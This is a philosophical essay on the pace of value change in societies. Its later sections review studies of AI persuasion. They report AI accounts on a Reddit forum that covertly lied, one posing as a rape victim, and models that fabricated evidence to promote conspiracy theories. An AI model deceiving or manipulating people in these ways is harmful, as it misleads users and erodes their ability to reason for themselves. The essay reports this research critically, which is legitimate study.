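Suppose a visitor who still holds Sunday's values hears Monday's people say that it isn't wrong to let a stranger drown. She can understand this as a moral disagreement, because they still call it wrong to break a promise or neglect a baby. If they disagreed with her about almost everything, it would be more reasonable for her to conclude that the meaning of "wrong" had changed. Baumberger and Brun make a similar point about theories. If a theory implied that it was right to hurt others for one's own enjoyment, people would conclude that it wasn't a theory of morality rather than revise their morals to fit it.

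Davidson's argument does not limit how fast a society's values can change, because it compares two sets of beliefs without considering the time between them. It applies equally to a change made overnight and one made over several centuries. At most, it limits how far apart two moralities can be while each side still recognises the other as having one. Davidson would have gone further, since he thought it made no sense to talk of beliefs that nobody could interpret. On his view, people past that limit would not have different values at all. Even if he was right, they would still leave strangers to drown. The limit also allows very large differences. Much of the agreement that interpreters rely on is about ordinary things such as tables and weather. Davidson later argued that interpreters must also share many values with the people they interpret, but the visitor has no trouble understanding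 Monday's people.

### Reasoning towards values one does not hold

Monday's people did not reason their way to their new values. It isn't obvious that anyone can, because someone who doesn't yet hold a value seems to lack the reasons that go with it.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Friends who have done it say that it is marvellous and that no human could understand. But becoming vampires changed what those friends enjoy, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence for anyone who still has human tastes. The person deciding can't know what it would be like, and it is unclear whether she should go by her current preferences or the ones she would acquire. Paul thinks that having a first child poses the same problem. She suggests that people can choose rationally in such cases if they base the choice on whether they want to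 discover who they would become. Monday's people are in the vampires' position, except that nobody offered them the choice. They all approve of their new morality, but they acquired that approval in the same change.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people do work their way towards new values, through a long process with no single moment of decision. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love music that doesn't yet move her. She can't listen for the music's sake, because she doesn't hear enough in it, and if she listened only for the grade, she would miss the point of the class. Callard says that such a person has "proleptic" reasons, which rest partly on a dim sense of the value she hopes to acquire and partly on something she already cares about. The wish to please a teacher, for example, may keep her listening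 until she listens for the music itself. Callard treats parenthood the same way. Many people prepare for it for years, by minding their friends' babies or imagining a family, before they make any choice that Paul would call transformative.

If Callard is right, reasoning towards a new value takes time, since the student learns what is good about the music only by listening to a lot of it. She also needs some of her present concerns to stay as they are. If she lost interest in her teacher's opinion, in finishing what she starts and in music all in the same month, she would stop going. A person can probably aspire to a few new values at a time, but not to a whole new set. Values can change faster than that, as the vampires' did, but then people haven't reasoned their way to them, and if the new values turn out to be good, that is because of whatever caused the change.

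### Jumping into the water

Paul Lorenzen thought a crew could leave the ship and build a raft while swimming. He argued that if there is no dry land, our ancestors must have built the first vessel at sea. They must have been able to swim and must have made a raft from driftwood, which later generations improved until it was so comfortable that nobody dared to leave it. Lorenzen was writing about language in 1968, and he wanted philosophers to imagine that they had none and rebuild it step by step, using only what they had already built. He and his colleagues later tried to construct ethics in a similar way, starting from people with conflicting aims who have to talk to one another.

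The one advantage of rebuilding in order over repairing at sea is that the builder knows what every part rests on. Sailors who replace planks one at a time may never find out that two rotten planks are holding each other up.

The swimmers need some way to tell a good raft from a bad one. If the raft is a new set of values, they have to judge it by values they already hold, so they are not starting from nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article includes an argument that dropping all one's beliefs and rebuilding is "close to cognitive suicide", since a person would have no trusted method left to rebuild with. Lorenzen's philosophers avoided this because they never left the ship. They discussed their artificial language in ordinary German and went home to families whom they treated according to ordinary morality. A society can't put its morality aside while it builds a new one,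 because it has to keep making moral decisions, such as who feeds the old.

The story about the ancestors doesn't support fast change either, because by Lorenzen's account the raft became a ship through generations of improvements. Monday's people woke up on a finished ship that they had neither built step by step nor inspected.

### Slow change can also go anywhere

So far the slow route has looked safer. But the people of the small country could have reached the same morality in about sixty years, by steps like these, roughly a decade apart:

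1. A son whose father beat him owes the father nothing.
2. Nor does a daughter whose father left when she was two.
3. In general, children owe their parents care in proportion to the care they received.
4. Brothers and sisters quarrel about how much that was, so families should put in writing who will do what.
5. If a family wrote nothing down, nobody should guess at what the children owe.
6. Strangers have even less claim on one another than parents have on their children, so they too owe only what they have agreed to.

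Each step fits most of what people believe when they take it. The first appeals to their hatred of cruelty, and the fourth to fairness between siblings. At every point nearly all their values stay fixed, as they do at the slowest pace in the 100-value example, and the piecemeal condition holds. Yet by the last step, their values allow the swimmer to swim past the drowning stranger.

Each coherence test compares a new value with the current ones, which include the results of earlier changes. The philosopher David Copp objected that this makes the standard of justification in reflective equilibrium drift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the method usually reply that they never promised it would track the moral truth perfectly, and that a belief can become better justified even while the standard drifts. They may be right, but they concede that passing these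 tests doesn't guarantee that values are moving in the right direction.

How far a society drifts depends on whether something keeps pushing it the same way. Suppose people's tests catch only changes larger than one unit. After 100 one-unit steps in random directions along a line, a society will typically be about 10 units from where it began, because most of the steps cancel. If every step goes the same way, it will be 100 units away. Each step looks the same in both cases, so people who examine only single steps can't tell which is happening.

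The push can come from the order in which people deal with conflicts, even without bad arguments. Baumberger and Brun note that this order can affect the outcome of mutual adjustment. In a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), the order of the cases affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Someone who only chooses which hard case people consider next could therefore change their values a great deal, even if those people test every step honestly. An AI system that millions of people consult about their families would be well placed to do this, whether or not anyone intended it.

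Slow change is worse than fast change in one respect. People whose values change overnight remember their old values, which gives them a reason to doubt the new ones. When the change takes sixty years, most of those who held the old values as adults are dead by the end, and their grandchildren never experienced a sudden change that might have alarmed them.

The objection shows that nobody can defend a slow pace on the grounds that it leads to good values, but it doesn't show that drift is bad. Most Europeans of 1700 would have been appalled by much of what their descendants came to believe about slavery, religion and the position of women. If being far from the starting point counted against a change, it would count against those changes too.

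The defence of gradual change has to be more modest. One benefit is that somebody had a reason for each step, and others can examine it later. When two people reach different conclusions, T. M. Scanlon, another defender of reflective equilibrium, recommends that they find the point where they diverged and ask which of them made the better decision there. Monday's people have no such point to return to, but a grandson who reads about the six steps might accept the first three and decide that people went wrong when they treated the lack of a written agreement as the lack of a duty.

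Gradual change also makes it easier to find out what caused the harm. If families start writing contracts and, over the next decade, old people begin to turn up in hospitals with nowhere to go, people will suspect the contracts. If forty values changed in the same week, the cause could be any of them or some combination.

People can also turn back for a while. In the years after the fourth step, plenty of families still care for their parents without a contract, and others can see how they manage and do the same. Turning back gets harder with time. By the sixth step, people have planned their working lives around having no parents to look after, and few have a spare room.

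## How fast do a society's values normally change?

A typical public attitude in the United States moves by about one percentage point every four years. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, measured this using 483 questions from the General Social Survey, which has interviewed Americans since 1972. The survey had asked each question at least three times over at least ten years, and the median answer moved by 0.24 points a year. At that pace, a view would take about two centuries to spread from a quarter of the population to three quarters. Answers to only about one question in twenty moved by more than 0.97 points a year.

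If each of those fast questions represented a value in flux, about five values in 100 would be in flux, half as many as at the slowest pace in the 100-value example. The comparison is very rough, partly because many of the questions are about things like confidence in Congress rather than values. Surveys also seldom cover matters that nobody disputes, such as whether parents should feed their babies, so they probably overstate the share of values that is changing. But Rosenfeld measured long trends, which miss views that rise and then fall back.

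### Change by generations

Ronald Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, but form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Someone who grew up hungry will therefore keep putting security first even after their country becomes rich, and the country's values will change slowly, mainly as such people die. Inglehart expected prosperity to take 15 or 20 years to begin to affect the electorate.

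In 1970, interviewers asked people in six West European countries to choose between goals. Inglehart called those who chose order and steady prices materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government post-materialists. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. To check whether the young would become more materialist as they aged, Inglehart followed each birth cohort until 2006, using later European surveys and the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Each cohort's answers shifted with the economy, especially with inflation, but the cohorts didn't become more materialist with age. Overall, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but were slightly behind by 2006.

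This is a big change for 35 years, though it looks bigger than it was because people were asked to rank goals. Someone who moves free speech above steady prices still wants steady prices. The change has also stalled. People born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before, and Inglehart attributed this to stagnant incomes, unemployment and cuts to the welfare state.

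Generational change puts little strain on Neurath's boat, because no individual has to give up much and people with the old values stay around for decades to argue with those who have the new ones. If adults also changed their minds often, there would be less margin before change became too fast for coherence to check. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested whether they do, using 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their views are settled and their answers only vary from one survey to the next, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

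One question was whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been switching answers at random, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore count about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. This is probably too low, because some people with lasting changes would be among the 129, but even twice as many would be under 2%.

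Answers to 75 of the 183 questions showed no sign of lasting change. For most of the others, lasting change involved less than 1% of people, and it never exceeded 5%. Where age made a difference, younger adults usually changed more. One exception was whether ageing parents should live with their children, on which older people changed more, perhaps because they had started to face the question themselves.

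Two studies with more data support a weaker version of this result. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries, and found that adults do undergo lasting changes over their lives, but that these are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* used 609 measures and reached much the same conclusion.

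Kiley and Vaisey's method could miss an influence that reached the whole population at once. If something moved everybody's answers by the same amount in the same direction, their model would count it as a change in the average, not as updating by individuals. The change would still show up in ordinary polls.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Support for same-sex marriage changed the most of all the attitudes in Rosenfeld's data. It rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, an average of 1.76 points a year, about seven times the median pace. Gallup (2023) has a separate series that starts in 1996, and *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports the latest figure.

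| Year | Americans who thought same-sex marriage should be legally valid |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% |
| 1999 | 35% |
| 2005 (August) | 37% |
| 2009 | 40% |
| 2011 (May) | 53% |
| 2015 (May) | 60% |
| 2023 | 71% |
| 2025 | 68% |
| 2026 | 65% |

Small movements in this series mean little. In 2004, Gallup found 42% support in May, when interviewers had already asked about gay rights, and 32% in July, when they hadn't. But the long rise is far too big to come from question order. It also didn't come just from older people dying, since Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change among adults on all six of their questions about gay rights. The recent fall is mostly among Republicans, whose support has dropped from 49% in 2023, according to Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*, to 37% now.

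The change in views about who could marry was one of the fastest on record, and it took about 25 years, which is long enough for people to watch their neighbours' marriages and form a view. Meanwhile, some closely connected values, such as marital fidelity, hardly changed. In 2001, 7% of Americans thought it morally acceptable for married people to have affairs, and Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* puts the figure at 8% in 2025.

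Campaigners used these fixed values to argue for the change. *Why Marriage Matters* (Erickson, 2011) reports that 72% of people polled in Oregon said couples like themselves married to declare their love and commitment in public. When asked why same-sex couples might want to marry, 42% said it was for rights and benefits such as tax advantages, and another 22% didn't know. The campaigners had been talking about rights, which confirmed people's impression that gay couples wanted something other than marriage, so they switched to commitment, family and the Golden Rule. According to *Persuasion Through Values-Based Conversations*, by Freedom to Marry, an organisation that led the campaign, its allies in Maine held 172,096 conversations between March 2011 and November 2012. Campaigners typically began by asking voters to rate their support and give their reasons, and later often asked married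 voters what their own marriages meant to them. Maine had rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and accepted it in 2012.

This looks like the piecemeal condition, with people testing one new value against several old ones. But it is the campaigners' account, and it can't be the whole explanation, because support had been rising for two decades before the switch. Rosenfeld dates the turn to around 1992, and points to Bill Clinton's presidential campaign and the growing number of gay people who came out to their friends. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) says there is little evidence about what changed people's views. *Same Sex Different Attitudes*, from The Society Pages, reports that when the Pew Research Center asked people why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone who was gay, and far fewer mentioned equal rights. Knowing someone gay may well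 lead people to apply values they already have, but it may also just make them fond of that person.

Some neighbouring values also changed. Since 2001, Americans have become more accepting of divorce, sex outside marriage and polygamy (from 7% to 21% by 2025). In 2026, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reported that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours it tracks, including birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage, had dropped by six to nine points in a single year. The survey sampled about 1,000 people, so the drop could easily come from an odd sample. If the next few surveys confirm it, attitudes on several subjects will have changed at once, and much faster than support for same-sex marriage rose.

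### Japan after 1868 and Germany after 1945

Surveys cover only a few decades in fairly calm countries. Some societies have changed far more at once without falling apart, which seems to count against the piecemeal condition.

In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a group of samurai overthrew Japan's military government in the emperor's name. The new leaders abolished the feudal domains in 1871, ordered children to school in 1872, conscripted commoners in 1873, and in 1876 stopped the samurai from wearing swords and ended their hereditary stipends. A samurai born in 1840 had learned that birth fixes a person's place and that fighting was his class's job. By the time he was 36, he had lost his stipend and farmers' sons were serving in the army.

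Duties to parents and superiors stayed in place, and the leaders relied on them heavily. In the Imperial Rescript on Education of 1890, which schools read aloud at ceremonies, the emperor told pupils to honour their parents and to offer themselves to the state in an emergency. The Civil Code of 1898 gave the head of each household authority over its members. Some of this tradition was newer than it looked. The historian Carol Gluck describes in *Japan's Modern Myths* (1985) how much work it took to put the emperor at the centre of ordinary people's loyalties.

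The change also required force. Crowds rioted against conscription and burned schools, and more than 10,000 people died when samurai rebelled in Satsuma in 1877. The values that stayed fixed did harm too, because later governments used the same loyalty to send people to war.

In West Germany, people's views changed much more slowly than their institutions. Nazi rule collapsed in the spring of 1945, and a democratic constitution followed in 1949. Anna and Richard Merritt's *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (1970) reports surveys from the American zone in 1945 and 1946 in which an average of 47% thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. In 1951, a German polling institute asked when in the century the country had been best off. Only 2% said the present, while 42% chose the peacetime years under Hitler. By 1970, according to the political scientist David Conradt,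 81% chose the present and 5% the Hitler years.

That change took about twenty years, helped by an economic boom and a new generation. Germans could also draw on much that predated Nazism. The Civil Code of 1900 stayed in force, the churches kept their congregations, and the first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. For many people, giving up Nazism must have meant going back to things they had believed before it, such as that the state may not murder people. The process started only after total defeat and a foreign occupation, so it is not a model of how to change values quickly.

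In both countries, the laws changed within a few years, but values took a generation to change and family life stayed largely intact. These cases show that societies can survive very fast institutional change, but they are poor evidence that a society can replace most of its values that quickly.

### The Crow and the end of the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about a worse case in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, lived by hunting buffalo and fought the Sioux and others for their territory. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, and the United States government had confined the Crow to a reservation and ended war between tribes. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would say little about the years since the buffalo went away, explaining that "after this nothing happened."

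Lear asks what it would mean for this to be literally true. A Crow warrior showed courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat past it, or by striking an armed enemy with it and getting away. Much of the rest of life, from cooking a meal to naming a child, got its point from hunting and war. Once the fighting had ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did would count as taking a stand, so he could neither succeed nor fail at being a brave warrior.

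The Crow's values still fitted together, and nobody had argued them out of their view of courage, but they had lost the way of life in which they could act on it. A society can therefore suffer a loss this severe and still pass the test of coherence that Neurath's boat depends on.

Plenty Coups relied on two old Crow values that still applied on a reservation, trust in dreams and respect for learning. As a boy he had dreamed of a storm that knocked down every tree except the one where the chickadee lived, a bird the Crow admired because it listens and learns from others. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the plains and that the Crow would survive if they learned as the chickadee does. Lear uses "radical hope" to mean hope for a good life that one doesn't yet have the concepts to describe. Plenty Coups urged young people to get an education, and the Crow kept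 part of their land, though they lost most of it and much of their ritual. When they took up the Sun Dance again in 1941, they had to learn it from the Shoshone.

Lear bases a great deal on one sentence. It reached Linderman through interpreters, and the old man who said it may only have been expressing grief. It is also uncomfortable to draw a lesson about hope from a conquest. Still, if Lear is roughly right, values can lose their use within about a decade when the activities that gave them meaning stop.

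### Neurath's plan and Popper's objection

When Neurath had the chance to rebuild an economy, he wanted to do it all at once rather than plank by plank. In January 1919, soon after revolution had ended the Bavarian monarchy, he urged the workers' council in Munich to socialise the whole economy. In March the Bavarian government made him head of a central economic office. He wanted planners to work out production directly from people's needs and the available materials, and eventually to do without money. He opposed taking over firms or industries one at a time, because they would still have to follow the market. Two short-lived soviet republics followed in April. After troops crushed the second, a court sentenced Neurath to 18 months for assisting treason, but the Austrian government brought him home. He published his fullest version of the boat image two years later.

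He could have said in his defence that an economy is only part of a society, and that Bavarians would have kept their families, their language and most of their morals. He had also studied war economies, and knew that governments had recently planned a lot of production in physical quantities rather than money. Even so, ownership, wages, prices and trade are a lot to change at once.

The philosopher Karl Popper defended the opposite approach, which he called piecemeal social engineering, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that reformers should change one institution, compare the result with what they expected, and correct it. His main reason was that every reform has unforeseen effects, and people learn from mistakes only if they can tell which change caused them. If a government makes ten changes in a year and things get worse,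 there are 1,023 possible causes, counting combinations of changes.

Popper thought the planners of a whole society would also lose the complaints they need. A total plan hurts so many people that the planners have to ignore or suppress most protests, and then they can't find out what is going wrong. He added that such planners are tempted to mould people to fit the new society. Once they do that, nothing can show that the plan has failed, because they can say that anyone unhappy with it hasn't been moulded enough. This last argument applies directly to values, as the case of Monday's people showed.

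Popper's distinction between piecemeal and total reform isn't sharp. He accepted that a long series of small reforms could transform a country's class structure, and said the difference lay in how cautious and ready for surprises the reformers are. He was also writing about institutions, which governments change on purpose and can sometimes change back. Nobody directed the change in American views on marriage, but his reason for changing few things at once applies even without a planner, because people need to trace harm to its cause however the change began.

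### Has culture already been drifting too fast?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the values of modern societies began changing faster than is safe long before AI. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024) and related essays, he compares cultures to species. Norms change partly by accident, and many of the changes are harmful. In the past, selection removed harmful changes because cultures with bad norms shrank, lost wars or copied more successful neighbours. This works only if there are many different cultures, selection is strong, and norms change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

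Hanson argues that all of these conditions have weakened over the last few centuries. Thousands of peasant cultures merged into national ones, whose elites increasingly share one world culture. Famine and conquest now seldom destroy a culture. Norms change faster, and people admire the activists who change them. Competition among many rivals still eliminates bad products and badly run firms, but it can't eliminate a mistake that nearly every country makes. Hanson's main example is fertility, which has fallen below replacement level in most of the rich world. He expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become dominant if nothing changes.

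It seems fair to reply that selection favoured values that spread, whether or not they were good, and for much of history those included a willingness to conquer and enslave the neighbours. A society can also correct itself without dying out, because people can see that a norm is doing harm and argue against it. And the median pace of 0.24 points a year doesn't suggest a culture out of control, at least in the United States since the 1970s.

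But this reply has two weaknesses. First, Hanson compares the modern pace of change with that of peasant societies, for which there are no surveys, so a change that looks slow compared with the shift in views on same-sex marriage may be very fast by fifteenth-century standards. Second, arguing only helps if people can see the harm in time. The effects of a norm about family size take two or three generations to appear in full, and by then hardly anyone remembers living under the old norm. Hanson could be right about this even if the piecemeal condition has held throughout, because a long series of well-tested steps can still lead to a bad result.

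### How technology changes morality

The contraceptive pill seems to have done more to change sexual morality than elections or arguments did. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues call this kind of process technomoral change. A technology gives people new options and alters the consequences of old ones, so familiar reasons stop applying or start to apply to new cases. Many parents had opposed sex before marriage partly because it could leave a daughter with a child and no husband. Once she was on the pill, they could care about her just as much as before and still find this reason much weaker.

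Technology can also change norms through habit, without any reasoning. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, gives the example of software for people who supervise swarms of rescue drones. If the software puts certain alerts at the top of the screen, operators get used to dealing with those, and in time their organisation treats this as how the job should be done. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, point out that nobody can simulate a whole society in a laboratory, so the full effects of a disruptive technology become clear only after people start using it.

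Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel argued in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022) that earlier accounts didn't fully explain why moral changes brought about by technology are disruptive. They proposed that a technology can leave people unsure what is right, some more than others. One of their cases is brain death. Before mechanical ventilators, people whose brains had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their hearts stopped too, so nobody had to decide which of these was death. With a ventilator, a patient could have a beating heart and no prospect of waking. Doctors had to decide whether turning off the machine would kill the patient, and surgeons who had just learned to transplant hearts wanted to know whether they could take the patient's heart.

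Very few values were in question. People still thought that killing was wrong and that doctors should save those they could, and they used both convictions to argue about the new cases. Even so, the change took a long time. A committee at Harvard proposed in 1968 that irreversible coma should count as death, and American lawyers agreed on a model law in 1981. In Japan, prosecutors investigated a surgeon who had transplanted a heart in 1968, and parliament didn't pass a law on transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997. Even then, the law applied only to people who had agreed in writing.

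## How far does AI move people's views, and how many at once?

In experiments, a 15-minute conversation with an AI system moves people's opinion of a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and most of the change is gone within a year. The effect seems to be far smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it argues with them only if the subject comes up. These results bear on the argument's second premise, that AI could move many values within a short time, but they don't test it directly, because the researchers measured opinions rather than values, and mostly on one subject.

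### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported the research. In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. Some partners were AI models and some were people, and the researchers didn't tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion.

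The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. Besides ordinary online workers, they recruited the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The third experiment repeated the test with professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

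| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI did better than the humans on all ten subjects. Its lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, so the lead probably came from how much it could write.

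A shift of 13 points is an average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could come from everyone moving 13 points, or from a quarter of people moving 52 points while the rest did not move. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a ten-point shift to going into a bar with a mild dislike of beer and coming out lukewarm about it, but still preferring wine.

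Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of these changes may have been small, since a move from 45 to 55 would presumably count as switching sides.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they tell researchers, although it is easier to give away a small bonus one has just received than money one already had.

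### Petitions and conspiracy theories

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. After a conversation of about seven minutes, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group in one experiment (about 13 more people in every 100), and 19.7 points higher in another (about 20 more).

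The AI models and instructions that most changed people's opinion of a petition weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. In the second experiment, for example, telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the change in opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Most of those signatures pose no problem for coherence as a check on changing values, because people who sign a petition for a cause they already support haven't changed their views.

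AI's effect on false beliefs is more troubling. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards made little difference.

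A simple instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments helped much more. With it, the model raised belief in the theory by only 4.6 points, about a third as much as before, and debunked theories about as well as ever. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In some of these, it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When the model did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by choosing true facts that suggested something false.

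The company behind the model can make a large difference too. In another experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to make up evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories anyway and lowered belief by 14 points.

All these people started out unsure, with an average belief of about 55, and people with firm views might well move less. The participants could also recover quickly. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and those who had heard the case for a theory ended up believing it slightly less than at the start.

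### Eight weeks with a chatbot

Few people use a chatbot to have their mind changed about a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which AI openly tried to persuade them.

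Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If 100 people were ranked by their view of the policy, a person in the middle would pass one of them after the covert persuasion and about 14 after the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

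The open conversation worked about as well as the other experiments would suggest, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI and conspiracy beliefs, some participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by about nine points, and the warning had no detectable effect. The difference more likely arose because the open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot could only try to persuade people when they mentioned it. Most people probably don't discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot very often.

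The comparison may also overstate the relative effect of the open conversation. That conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of anything the covert chatbot said in the first week.

### Do people choose to listen?

To be persuaded, people have to receive a message and then accept it (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Laboratory experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. Most research on AI persuasion measures how attitudes change when people have no choice about hearing the message, according to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

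Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the experiments are a very poor guide to real campaigns because, unlike voters, people who sign up for a study have volunteered their attention and perhaps don't hold their views very strongly. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 13 points, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points.

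Simon similarly argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Simon reports cost estimates from Chen and colleagues that support this. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign would find that saving useful, but it wouldn't gain a new kind of power.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of the spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But results for advertisements may not apply to conversations, and the Republicans could have lost for other reasons and might have done even worse without the advertisements.

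Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall ability to persuade is somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's. But Linch also describes one case where AI did well outside the laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts seem to have changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. The accounts' success fits Tadepalli's argument fairly well, because people go to that forum to hear the other side.

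A low reply rate to political texts is weak evidence about how much an AI assistant could persuade people, because a campaign has to interrupt strangers, while people go to an assistant with a question and want to hear the answer. The eight-week experiment is better evidence against the worry about AI's influence, because its participants were already using the chatbot and their views still hardly moved. Its main weakness is that it covered only one economic policy. People may ask a chatbot about their marriage, their children's behaviour or a sick parent much more often than they ask about tariffs.

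### Opinions and values

Changing people's opinion of a policy usually doesn't change their values. Suppose a man opposes a ban on phones in schools because he wants his daughter to be able to ring him in an emergency. An AI system tells him that pupils can still ring home from the school office, and he decides to support the ban. This argument persuades him only because he is still concerned for his daughter. The piecemeal condition holds in this case.

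Much of the persuasion in the experiments probably works through facts and arguments. In *Just the Facts*, the AI had a clearly smaller effect on conspiracy beliefs only when the researchers told it not to rely on evidence or reasoned counterargument. People who change their minds because of a fact must already have had some reason to care about it.

People are bad at telling whether the facts they are given are true. In the experiments on British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the partner had made things up. If the claim that pupils can ring from the office is false, the father will support a ban that works against what he cares about, even though his values haven't changed. Coherence with his other values won't protect him, because the false claim fits them well.

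AI can also change what people do without changing how they understand it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but their explanations of inflation and grasp of economic concepts stayed largely the same. This seems harmless for household budgets, but people who repeatedly follow AI advice about how to treat their relatives may come to think of that conduct as normal.

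Moral advice bears more directly on whether AI can change a society's values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI changed people's stance on a moral question. But people can change their stance on one question without changing their values. Someone may decide that a friend was right to break a promise and still value keeping promises as much as before.

### How long the change lasts

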